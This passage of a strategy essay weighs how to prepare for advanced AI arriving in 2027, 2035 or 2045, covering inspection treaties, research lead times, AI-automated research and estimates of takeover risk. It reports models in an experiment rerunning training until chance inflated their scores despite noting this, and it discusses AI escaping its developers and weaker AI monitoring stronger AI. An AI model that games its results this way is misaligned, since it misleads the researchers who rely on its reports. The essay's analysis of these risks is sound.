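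His confidence rests on his view that superintelligence will emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment offers total control. A fast takeoff of the kind Lifland and colleagues now consider likely would be much harder to ride out. Dispersed data centres offer little protection if one country's AI can design weapons that the other has never seen, and none against an AI that escapes its own developers. The aim of the Rideout strategy suits any timeline, but the strategy is less likely to succeed on a short one because hardening power grids and moving data centres takes years. Jackson (2026), also at RAND, finds in a set of scenarios in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones over time, which mainly helps people who have enough time for that to happen.

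Most of this work is still worth starting under a short deadline, because even a half-finished programme gives some protection. A power company that has secured a third of its substations by 2027 is safer than one that has secured none. Partial progress helps less with inspection treaties, since inspectors who can visit only a third of the sites may do little to reassure a country that fears cheating.

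### If advanced AI comes in 2035 or 2045

Suppose the United States proposed an AI inspectorate this month and governments followed the nuclear schedule. They would found the agency in 2030, agree on full safeguards for declared data centres in 2044, and give inspectors real powers to look for hidden ones in 2070. If companies automated AI research by the end of 2027, none of this would exist yet. By the end of 2035 the agency would exist but have limited rights, and by the end of 2045 the full safeguards would be about a year old.

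Governments could probably beat that schedule, since they can learn from the IAEA's mistakes and use AI to help with the paperwork and the search. They could also take longer, because the weapons talks have taken 13 years to reach the drafting stage and data centres matter more to the economy than reactors did in 1953. RAND has warned that strategists had time to adapt to nuclear weapons but may not have it with AGI.

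Domestic institutions would gain the most if advanced AI arrived in the mid-2030s. By the end of 2035, Illinois would have completed about eight rounds of audits, and New York would have nine years of incident reports and staff familiar with them. Courts would have ruled on the first disputed fines. American and Chinese inspectors could have practised at a few facilities and learned how the other side behaves when something goes wrong.

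Establishing effective inspections in China would take longer than signing an agreement with its government. Farrell and Shalizi describe how local officials there distort figures to please their superiors, who then look for better measures. The central government could honestly declare every data centre it knew about and still miss some. Inspectors would need their own sources of information, which are easier to obtain after ten years of routine visits than after 120 days.

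An older institution is not always better, because regulators can suffer capture, meaning they come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. The US Federal Aviation Administration was 60 years old and employed many engineers when the first of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018. It had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate, since the companies have most of the experts and can pay them far more. Under the Accord, each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives an auditor who hopes for another contract a reason to be lenient. That habit could be well established by 2035. Governments could reduce the risk cheaply now by appointing the auditors themselves and publishing their findings.

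Rules can also become outdated as technology changes. If better methods kept cutting the computing needed for a given ability threefold every year, as in the estimate MIRI uses, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 5 × 10²¹ in 2035, far below New York's threshold. The state's inspectors might then be watching the largest models while small companies trained equally dangerous ones without having to report anything. Legislators could lower the threshold or base the law on what a model can do, but a regulator that had spent nine years supervising a few large companies would not be ready for thousands of small developers.

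By 2045 the balance of power may have changed as well. The state laws and the Accord reach mainly American companies, while Forethought considers the United States and China about equally likely to lead if AI research is automated that late. Treaties can preserve an old balance for a long time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A council that gave the United States and China special authority over AI might look just as dated to a country that had since caught up with them.

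A more equal balance could also make a treaty easier to reach. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up and each side could gain from restraining the other. An American government that expects to lose its lead by 2045 therefore has a reason to start negotiating while it can still use that lead to bargain with China.

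## Slow research and training people

An inspectorate needs people who know how to inspect an AI, and training them takes several years. They can't certify that an AI has safe goals until researchers work out what it means for an AI to have a goal and how to tell what that goal is. That research may take several decades.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord lists other work that takes years to produce results, including founding a research field, building a movement, completing a doctorate, rising through a government and training students in AI safety. Most of these achieve less than quicker options over the next three years, but can achieve more over ten or twenty because their results compound. For example, a researcher who trains three others, each of whom trains three more, has added twelve people to the field.

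### How fields and careers grow

Ord saw this happen with AI governance, the study of how societies should control AI. When he first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what "AI governance" meant. Hundreds of people now work in it, and many governments want their help. Growth from one person to 300 in ten years would average 77% a year.

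Few fields will match that, because growth is easiest from a tiny start and the success of ChatGPT gave governments a strong reason to hire Dafoe's colleagues. Forethought's research note on timelines offers a more modest guide. It puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a field would be 2.4 to 7.5 times its present size by the end of 2035 and 6 to 69 times by the end of 2045, though the second range is too wide to be much of a forecast. Forethought also warns that a movement can fizzle out, lose its money or drift away from its values.

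The note gives three examples of work that is worth more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027: telling school pupils and university students about AI safety, supporting candidates for junior political offices, and helping an AI safety field develop in China. Most of the difference is due to the years such work takes to have an effect. A 16-year-old who becomes interested in 2027 might finish a first degree in 2033 and a doctorate in 2038. A candidate who wins a seat in a state legislature in 2028 might reach Congress in 2034 and lead an important committee in the 2040s.

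Waiting to see whether AI comes late before starting a field leaves that field smaller. At 25% growth a year, a field that starts five years later will be about a third of the size it would otherwise have been on any given date. A funder can't easily make up the difference with a large grant, because new recruits need experienced people to teach them.

### Serial time and parallel effort

Some work goes faster when more people do it, and some doesn't. Parallel effort is work that people can divide among themselves and do at the same time. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, because each depends on the result of the one before. If a research programme has S years of serial steps and P researcher-years of parallel work, and N researchers share the parallel work, then roughly:

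years to finish = S + P ÷ N

Suppose a research problem requires 12 years of work that must be done in sequence (S) and 600 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people (P). Fifty researchers would need 24 years, 600 would need 13, and 6,000 would still need a little over 12. Hiring even more would save almost no time, because funding more researchers shortens only the work that can be divided.

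The economist Phil Trammell applies the same idea to AI in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), a report for Epoch AI. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times over. A better tool, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

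Foundational research on minds and goals probably takes a lot of serial time, because many steps depend on earlier ones. To prove that an AI will never resist correction, researchers would first need a definition of resistance that covers subtle kinds, such as persuading the operator not to intervene. Then they would need a theorem about which systems meet the definition, and after that a way to check whether a real neural network is one of those systems. Nobody can do much on the theorem while the definition is wrong, and finding out that it is wrong may take years. Similarly, Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 using geometry that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854. Even a thousand assistants in 1850 would have had to develop that geometry first.

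Testing how current models behave is much easier to do in parallel than theory, since a thousand people can try a thousand different tests this month. A funder who expects AI in 2028 therefore has good reason to pay for tests. But if making AI safe also requires twelve years of theoretical work in which each step depends on the last, no number of tests will be enough. Nobody knows how many years of such sequential work are needed, and this uncertainty underlies much of the disagreement about whether slow research matters.

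### Benson-Tilsen's case for slower work

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that building AGI is itself largely a serial problem, because it requires major ideas about intelligence and people will probably have to discover many of them in order. Companies have increased their computing power enormously, but the number of people having such ideas has not grown nearly as much. He gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and put his median at around 2075, though he admitted that he had almost no idea how much more understanding it would take.

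Benson-Tilsen also objected to the idea that AGI must be close because nobody can see what is blocking it. A bridge holds weight because an engineer made it hold, not just because nothing stops it. He thought people misread language models in a similar way. When a person talks sensibly about an area of mathematics, listeners can usually infer that the person could apply the ideas to an unfamiliar problem. He argued that this inference fails for language models, which have learned from vastly more text than a person has.

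Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI kept succeeding at new tasks but said it did much worse on truly novel ones, and he asked why anyone was sure that current research would soon close the gap.

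Demski replied that AI companies had already changed their methods twice when an older one was reaching its limits, first by training models on people's judgements of their answers and later by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. He added that AI only has to be good enough at AI research to fix its own remaining weaknesses, even if it doesn't match people at everything, and that researchers who fail to build such an AI can try again. He also admitted that his median timeline moved between a few years and a few decades depending on whom he had been talking to, which is a good reason to distrust confidence in either short or long timelines.

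Events have favoured Demski. In 2025 he conceded that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error. In 2026 a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Benson-Tilsen's median of about 2075 is also decades later than most forecasts made in 2026. Benson-Tilsen could still say that proving a theorem is different from inventing the concepts that make a new science possible.

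His argument about funding holds up better, because it doesn't depend on the date. Suppose ten funders all correctly believe that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. Each pays for the top few projects on nearly the same list. A project that would help in thirty years gets nothing from any of them, even if AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving that late. Researchers then stop proposing such projects, and the funders, who see no good ones, conclude that they aren't missing anything. The argument relies on extra money doing less good as fast projects receive more of it, which is plausible because money can't shorten their serial steps either.

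Of the slow projects, Benson-Tilsen most wants to enhance human intelligence. He argues that if alignment is too hard for today's researchers but not for more intelligent ones, producing those people a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. A method that worked on embryos would have to be developed and shown to be safe, and the first children would then need about twenty years to grow up. They would probably start work after 2045, so the plan mostly suits a world in which governments have agreed to a long halt. A method that worked on adults would be much faster, if anyone could find one.

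### Whether AI will do the research itself

All these lead times are for work done by people. If AI can soon do it, a research programme that would take people twenty years might take a few months, and there would be little point in starting a student on a doctorate now.

The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI can also check old proofs quickly. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from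 the company Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to write a computer-checked version of a human proof about 15,000 pages long.

AI also seems to be speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

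Tests of whole research projects have gone much worse for AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much slower it made training. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, despite writing in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Newer models that had already been exposed to the published method did better but still fell short of it.

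Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of its versions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of its budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, it added caveats and carried on. A different model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

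Neither experiment is conclusive. Owen and Bye tested models against a single human discovery, and the graders in the other study knew that an AI had written the papers. Both experiments used models that companies have since improved on, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. But in November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work.

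The difference between the proofs and the failed projects may be how easily someone can check the answer. Lean checks a proof at once, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. No program can check whether a research question is worth asking. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a bad sign for research on what goals are.

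This gap could make the safety problem harder. Much of the work of making AI more capable can be scored, for example by how quickly a model trains or how many problems it solves, but much of the foundational work on safety can't. If AI speeds up scored work more, it will bring superintelligence closer faster than it helps people prepare. Waiting for AI to do the slow research is then a gamble that its judgement will catch up before its other abilities become dangerous.

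### Which lead times AI can shorten

Unlike a large grant, AI can reduce serial time as well as parallel effort, because it can carry out a single chain of reasoning faster than a person. Suppose that in the research programme with 12 serial years and 600 researcher-years of parallel work, half of the serial time goes into proofs and calculations, which AI does ten times as fast, and the other half into judgements that AI can't yet speed up. The serial part then falls from 12 years to 6.6, and it would still take six years if AI did the proofs and calculations instantly.

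AI can help far more with the work that can be done in parallel. Forethought's note points out that once AI can do a job, an employer can take on as many equally skilled AI workers as it can pay for, without searching for candidates. Trammell adds that new copies can start with everything the existing ones know, so they don't need years of education. He still expects a limit to how many can usefully work together at once. Today's copies also tend to share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If a million copies had the same wrong idea of what a goal is, they would mostly repeat the same mistake.

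| Work | What takes the time | What AI can probably shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems about AI agents | Finding and checking proofs | Nearly all of it |
| Deciding what to prove | Judging whether a definition captures the real danger | Some of it, and more if models' judgement improves |
| A doctorate | Learning a subject and practising research | Coding and reading, but less of the practice |
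| A political career | Elections, seniority and reputation | Very little |
| A safety field in China | Personal relationships and official permission | Translation and teaching materials |
| Enhancing human intelligence | Biology, safety trials and childhood | The laboratory research |

Trust is hard to build faster because people learn whether a colleague or a foreign government is reliable by seeing what they do when they could gain from breaking a promise, and it is hard to make those occasions come sooner. Elections are also hard to speed up because their dates are fixed.

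AI's effect on how researchers develop judgement is uncertain. Young researchers develop it by choosing bad questions and finding out months later why they were bad. AI might speed this up by running the experiments overnight, so that a student makes five years' worth of mistakes in one year. But it might also do so much of the junior work that students never make those mistakes. A laboratory that gives its junior work to AI in 2027 could save money that year but have few staff by 2035 who can tell good research from bad.

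For now, better AI makes trained researchers more valuable. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result the models reported, and could do so because they already knew the subject. If AI does most alignment research by 2029, someone will still have to decide whether to believe the results. People might eventually hand that decision to AI too, but they would first need evidence that the AI was honest, and collecting that evidence is part of the slow work.

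### If advanced AI comes in 2035 or 2045

If companies automated AI research at the end of 2027, hardly anyone who starts a doctorate next autumn would finish it in time. Outreach to school pupils would come much too late, and experienced researchers would usually do more good by working on existing systems. Theory could be a partial exception, because a mathematician who has already written down the right conjecture about safe agents might get a proof within weeks. One still looking for the right definitions would probably run out of time. Training would still have some value, since a doctoral student can leave halfway through to work on something urgent.

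Doctorates and new fields would fit much better into a timeline in which advanced AI arrives at the end of 2035. Students who start a doctorate next year would graduate in about 2032 and have three years to use their training. The research programme in the example, with 600 researchers and AI doing the proofs, would take 7.6 years and finish in the middle of 2034. Without AI, it would take 13 years and finish too late. If the judgements took nine years instead of six, the programme would be late even with AI, which is a reason to begin the judgements now and leave the proofs until AI gets cheaper. The person who is 16 in 2027 would probably still be a graduate student, and a politician who started in a state legislature might have just reached Congress.

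By 2045 the same 16-year-old would be 34 and could be running a laboratory or advising a president. A field would have had time to train a second generation of researchers, who could notice their teachers' mistakes if the field let them. Benson-Tilsen worries that people in AI safety defer to one another too much, and two decades of growth would make that worse if every student learned the same mistaken framework. A funder could reduce the risk by paying for several groups that disagree.

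An AI safety field in China would probably benefit the most if advanced AI arrives late. If China is as likely to lead by then as Forethought expects, Chinese researchers' caution could matter as much as American researchers'. Researchers who began working together in 2027 would have known one another for 18 years by 2045, while an American funder who waited until China was clearly ahead would still need introductions to Chinese researchers.

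## The case for concentrating on early arrival

A doctorate, an inspectorate and an AI safety field in China would all do more good if advanced AI arrived late. Someone can accept this and still spend all of next year on work that matters only if AI arrives early. How much attention an arrival date deserves depends on how likely it is and on leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AI arrives then. If a year's work would do three times as much good with AI arriving in 2028 as with AI arriving in 2040, the two dates deserve equal attention when 2028 is a third as likely as 2040.

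Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, observes that people have argued much more about likelihood than about leverage. He lists reasons to expect leverage to be higher if AI arrives early and reasons to expect it to be lower, and finds the first set slightly stronger.

### Neglect

If AI arrives in 2028, the people already working on the problem will have to do almost all the preparation, whereas if it arrives in 2045, everyone who joins them over the next two decades can help too. Suppose a field has 100 people, and AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in fifteen. If they divide their time evenly between the two cases for the first five years, preparation for early arrival gets 250 person-years of work. If AI hasn't arrived by then, all 100 turn to preparing for the later date, which gets 1,250 person-years in total. An extra year of work usually does more good where less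 has been done, which in this example is on preparing for early arrival.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He was partly answering Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, whose arguments mostly favoured building up the field first and solving its problems later. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of one extra year of work is then inversely proportional to the total the problem will ever receive, so:

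value of early work ÷ value of late work = P × N × R

P is how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival. N is how useful today's work would be if arrival is early compared with late. R is the total effort the late problem will receive, divided by the total for the early one. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on the early problem was worth about three times as much, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

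In his second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so that a field 1% larger today stays 1% larger. Under this assumption, late work was about one and a half times as valuable as early work. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. His colleagues' estimates of R ranged from 1.4 to 30.

Forecasts have since moved in favour of early work. Someone who now thinks the early period is as likely as the late one would replace 0.22 with 1, and if nothing else had changed, both models would favour early work. But Cotton-Barratt's early period ran for 20 years, to 2035, so his argument supports preparing for 2035 as well as for 2027.

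Early arrival also becomes less neglected as more people prepare for it. In his essay for Forethought, Ord strongly recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for early AI, but he thinks specialists already do a lot and may even be betting on early arrival. Delaney suggests measuring how the AI safety field divides its effort between possible arrival dates. Until somebody does, the claim that early arrival is neglected is much easier to defend for the world as a whole than for the specialists who make it most often. Even if preparing for late arrival will eventually get plenty of work, some of the tasks that have to start now may get none.

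### Danger

Early AI is probably more dangerous as well. Forethought expects an early takeoff to be faster, and many of the most practical defences use weaker AI that people trust to train and monitor stronger AI, which works badly if the stronger system is suddenly far ahead. However, today's models come to understand human values by learning from human writing, whereas a later kind of AI might learn mainly by winning games and be harder to teach those values. Forethought still thinks the risk of AI taking over is probably lower if AI arrives later.

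The more likely a disaster is, the more people can reduce the risk. If the chance is 2%, no amount of work can reduce it by more than two percentage points. Delaney calls the resulting argument "firefighting": someone who thinks disaster is unlikely overall will probably expect most of the risk to come from AI arriving unusually early, and should concentrate on that case.

This reasoning fails when the danger becomes extreme. For example, a project that multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.5 would raise a 50% chance to 60%, but a 5% chance only to about 7% and a 95% chance only to about 97%. The project does the most good where the outcome is most in doubt. Delaney therefore notes that very pessimistic people may do better to concentrate on late arrival, because humanity still has a decent chance in those worlds.

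That describes many advocates of halting AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would be fatal if anyone built it soon, so on their view safety research aimed at 2028 could do very little to change the outcome. Their campaign is urgent, but it aims to make superintelligence arrive late.

### Influence and foresight

Many people who work on AI safety today work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, as Forethought points out. If one of those companies develops transformative AI soon, it may well use these researchers' ideas. It might even consider unusual concerns, such as whether an AI can have experiences that matter morally. Safety researchers would probably have less influence over a government project in 2040, and less still over a Chinese one.

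Planning is also easier for a world that resembles the present one. *Timelines to what?* reports an argument by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that if AI arrives soon, people already know roughly which companies, countries, politicians and technical methods will matter. Researchers preparing for 2045 have to guess at all of these.

However, some people have more influence now than others. Delaney notes that many people in the field are still junior and would have much more authority in ten years. People who think the Trump administration is unlikely to listen to them also have more to hope for if advanced AI arrives later.

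Seeking influence can also lead people to compromise their principles. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord worried that companies might do this to please whoever is in power, and that people in AI safety might do it to please whichever companies are ahead. If AI arrived in 2036 under another government and from another company, they would have given up their principles for influence they could no longer use.

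### Switching from one plan to another

Delaney thinks it is easier to switch from a short-timeline plan to a long one than the reverse. If advanced AI doesn't arrive by 2028, a team that prepared for that date can start preparing for 2035, but a team that planned for 2035 can't go back and do the work that was needed before 2028. Forethought adds that researchers who come together to work on urgent problems can later move to other ones.

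Both make an exception for work that has to start early, such as building a community. Following the argument can also postpone slow work forever. If every year there is a 15% chance that AI will arrive within the next two years, the case for preparing for those two years is as strong in 2030 as in 2026, so nobody ever switches to slower work.

Some choices are also hard to reverse. In an example from *The practical value of flawed models*, someone in AI governance who expects AGI within a few years might ally with the current administration immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build expertise in industry or a federal agency. The next administration may not listen much to an ally of the previous one. The essay suggests there may even be a strong case that, in governance, overreacting to short timelines does more harm than underreacting, but it leaves the question open.

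People may also be unable to regain lost credibility. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if too much work conveyed confidence that AI was near, and it didn't appear on schedule, it could be harder to get attention for AI that came later. He thought people could guard against this.

Delaney suggests concentrating on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. This is a modest shift, which would move the target from 2030 to about the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, and would leave it in the 2030s on Ord's later forecast. Delaney's arguments support planning for 2027 only for people whose forecasts were already very short, or whose jobs, such as a post at a leading AI company, give them unusual influence now.

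### The argument from unequal costs

The argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much doesn't depend on any estimate of leverage. In Sarma and colleagues' version, if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will only have paid early for skilled staff and for ways to test and monitor AI, which it could use anyway.

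Suppose that being unprepared for early arrival would do 20 times as much harm as preparing for it unnecessarily. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is more than one in 21, or about 5%. A government that thinks AI will probably come late could therefore still be right to prepare for early arrival.

The result depends heavily on how many times worse it is to be unprepared than to be too cautious. If being unprepared is only three times as bad, concentrating on early arrival is justified when its probability is at least 25%. If it is a thousand times as bad, a probability of one in a thousand is enough, so the argument can justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues think people are likely to overestimate this ratio, because the harm from being unprepared is vivid and easy to trace to its cause, while the harm from excessive caution is spread widely and appears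 late. Money spent on a speculative danger also can't be spent on present ones.

They look for measures that do reasonably well across many possible arrival dates. For security policy, they fully accept the argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. They think such policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a testing facility built too early wastes little. The same reasoning doesn't support a crash programme to build AGI. If the expected date were wrong, the country would have spent far more and might have provoked its rivals into a race.

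Comparing how bad each mistake would be can also lead people to ignore how likely it is. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the interview with Wiblin, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than to maximise impact as a common error. Suppose an urgent project does 10 units of good if AI comes early and none if it comes late, while a slow project does none if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late. Someone minimising regret picks the urgent project, because it forgoes at most 6 units of good, while the slow one could forgo 10. But if early arrival has a 20% chance, the urgent project does 2 units of good on average and the slow one does 4.8.

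### Forethought's two kinds of impact

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's note in January 2026, think the usual case for early dates leaves out half of the calculation. They distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to reduce the risk that AI takes over. The other is to make the future better if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of each is a product of two terms:

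value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

value of improving the future = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

The second term matters because the value of each kind of work depends on how well the other problem goes. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of dictators would rule the world instead, and better institutions are no use if AI takes over. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter version of the note, measures value on a scale where 0 is the future after an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80%, and the future would then be worth 0.25. A project that raises the chance to 84% gains 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. A project that raises the value to 0.30 gains 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.

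Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of the future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the outcomes in the rows above it having gone well. Each cell lists Taylor's estimate first, then MacAskill's.

| | AI research automated by end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything: avoided | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
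| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics: avoided | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People neither fix bad values in place nor fail to strike good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

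MacAskill's estimates of value are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he doubts that people with good enough values will hold power. But choosing between dates requires only the ratio of the estimates, and both authors rate 2035 highest. Taylor's estimate for 2035 is 1.29 times hers for 2027, and MacAskill's is 1.54 times his. So if someone could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in a 2035 world, working on 2027 would be better only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's.

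Taylor and MacAskill think it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would clear that threshold, which is a reason to focus direct work against takeover on early dates. They think funders should aim closer to 2035. On a short timeline, there are too few capable people and too little time to train more, so tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully. On a longer one, projects would have had time to grow, and a slower takeoff might let funders pay for large numbers of AI researchers.

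They tentatively favour dates such as 2045 for work on improving the future. They expect a takeover to be less likely by then, so an improvement has a better chance of mattering. For example, if the chance of avoiding a takeover were 70% on an early date and 90% on a late one, the same improvement would be worth 29% more on the late date. They aren't sure whether people could achieve a larger or smaller improvement by then, because people would understand the problems better but have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

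### How sturdy the estimates are

The authors call their calculation rough and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first on another day. They first expected later futures to be better, but changed their minds, partly because they had underrated how much more likely China was to gain a decisive lead. They regard the two products as more important than the numbers. One number also seems slightly wrong. Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. Using 0.16 makes her 2035 about 75% more valuable than her 2045, down from 93%.

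The result depends heavily on what Taylor assumes about China. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead at 10% in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks such a lead would bring extreme concentration of power about half the time. For an American lead, she puts that risk at 22%, 10% and 7% in the same years. If China's chance stayed at 10% and the United States gained the difference, the first row of her estimates would rise from 76% in 2027 to 88% in 2035 and 90% in 2045. If the third and fourth rows also stayed at their 2035 levels in 2045, a late future would be worth about as much as a medium one.

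China may well become stronger, but how either country will govern itself in 2045 is much harder to predict. Ord told Wiblin that even the state America will be in by the late 2030s is very difficult to predict. Anyone who gives an American lead a 7% risk and a Chinese lead a 50% risk that far ahead is assuming that the political contrast between the two countries will last two decades.

The estimates also depend on counting a future as valuable only if it comes close to the best possible one. An official who aims to keep citizens alive could value avoiding a takeover equally at every date. The 29% and 54% thresholds would not apply to that official, and a slightly larger reduction in risk would be enough to favour 2027. The thresholds are also small compared with the tenfold difference in resources that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated, so even a weaker form of the neglect argument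 could overcome them.

Forethought doesn't estimate how much risk anyone could remove at each date, so its conclusion about direct work rests on judgement. It also deliberately leaves out how likely each date is, which matters because a date with twice the leverage of another but a tenth of the probability would deserve only a fifth as much attention.

### Combining probability with leverage

*Timelines to what?* suggests a way to combine the two. It starts from Greenblatt's rough estimate of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects. Some of these decisions may come before or after the technology itself. The essay then multiplies each period's share by a guess at leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Its multipliers are 3 for the years before 2029 and a third for those after 2036. The last two columns show the results with milder multipliers.

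| Period | Share of important decisions | Essay's multiplier | Resulting weight | Milder multiplier | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 23% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 1 | 37% |

The least important period becomes the most deserving of attention under the essay's multipliers, but the years after 2036 still come first under the milder ones. The essay adapts its multipliers from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong.

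The essay applies its weights to someone considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. In a simplified version, the student gives up any influence on decisions before 2029, worth 15 points, and gains 40% of the 45 points that fall between 2029 and 2036, which is 18, so the degree is slightly better than starting work now. If early work has three times the leverage of later work, the loss rises to 45 points and the degree is clearly worse. The degree becomes the worse choice once early leverage is more than 1.2 times later leverage, a threshold that even the milder multiplier of 1.5 exceeds. At a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to be as good as starting work now.

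## Planning when the date is unknown

The choice about a master's degree depended on how much more influence early work has than late work, which nobody can measure. Planners can partly avoid that problem by looking for actions that are worth taking no matter when AI arrives.

### Robust and timeline-contingent options

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues distinguish robust policies, which are worth adopting whether advanced AI comes early or late, from timeline-contingent ones, which are worth adopting only if it arrives within a particular period. The robust investments they list for a government are technical expertise, a first-rate ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. They think all of these would be useful in 2030 or 2050, even if the AI that arrived worked quite differently from today's. Their examples of contingent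 policies are strict near-term safety requirements, which assume AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes it isn't.

Many of the proposals that people make about AI can be sorted in the same way:

| Proposal | When it is worth doing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff who can test AI models | Early or late arrival | Officials need them for today's models and for any later kind |
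| Defending water and power companies against hackers | Early or late arrival | Existing AI already helps attackers |
| Ban on superintelligence until it is safe | Either, but more urgent if early | It ends when certain conditions are met, not on a date |
| Crash programme to build AGI first | Early arrival only | If AI came late, the country would have spent heavily and provoked its rivals |
| Six-month pause on AI experiments | Mainly early arrival | Six months is a small part of a twenty-year wait |
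| Teaching school pupils about AI safety | Mainly late arrival | Pupils need ten years or more to become researchers |
| Waiting for job losses before planning for them | Late arrival only | Rapid automation would outrun the planning |

### Jack Clark's "no regret" actions

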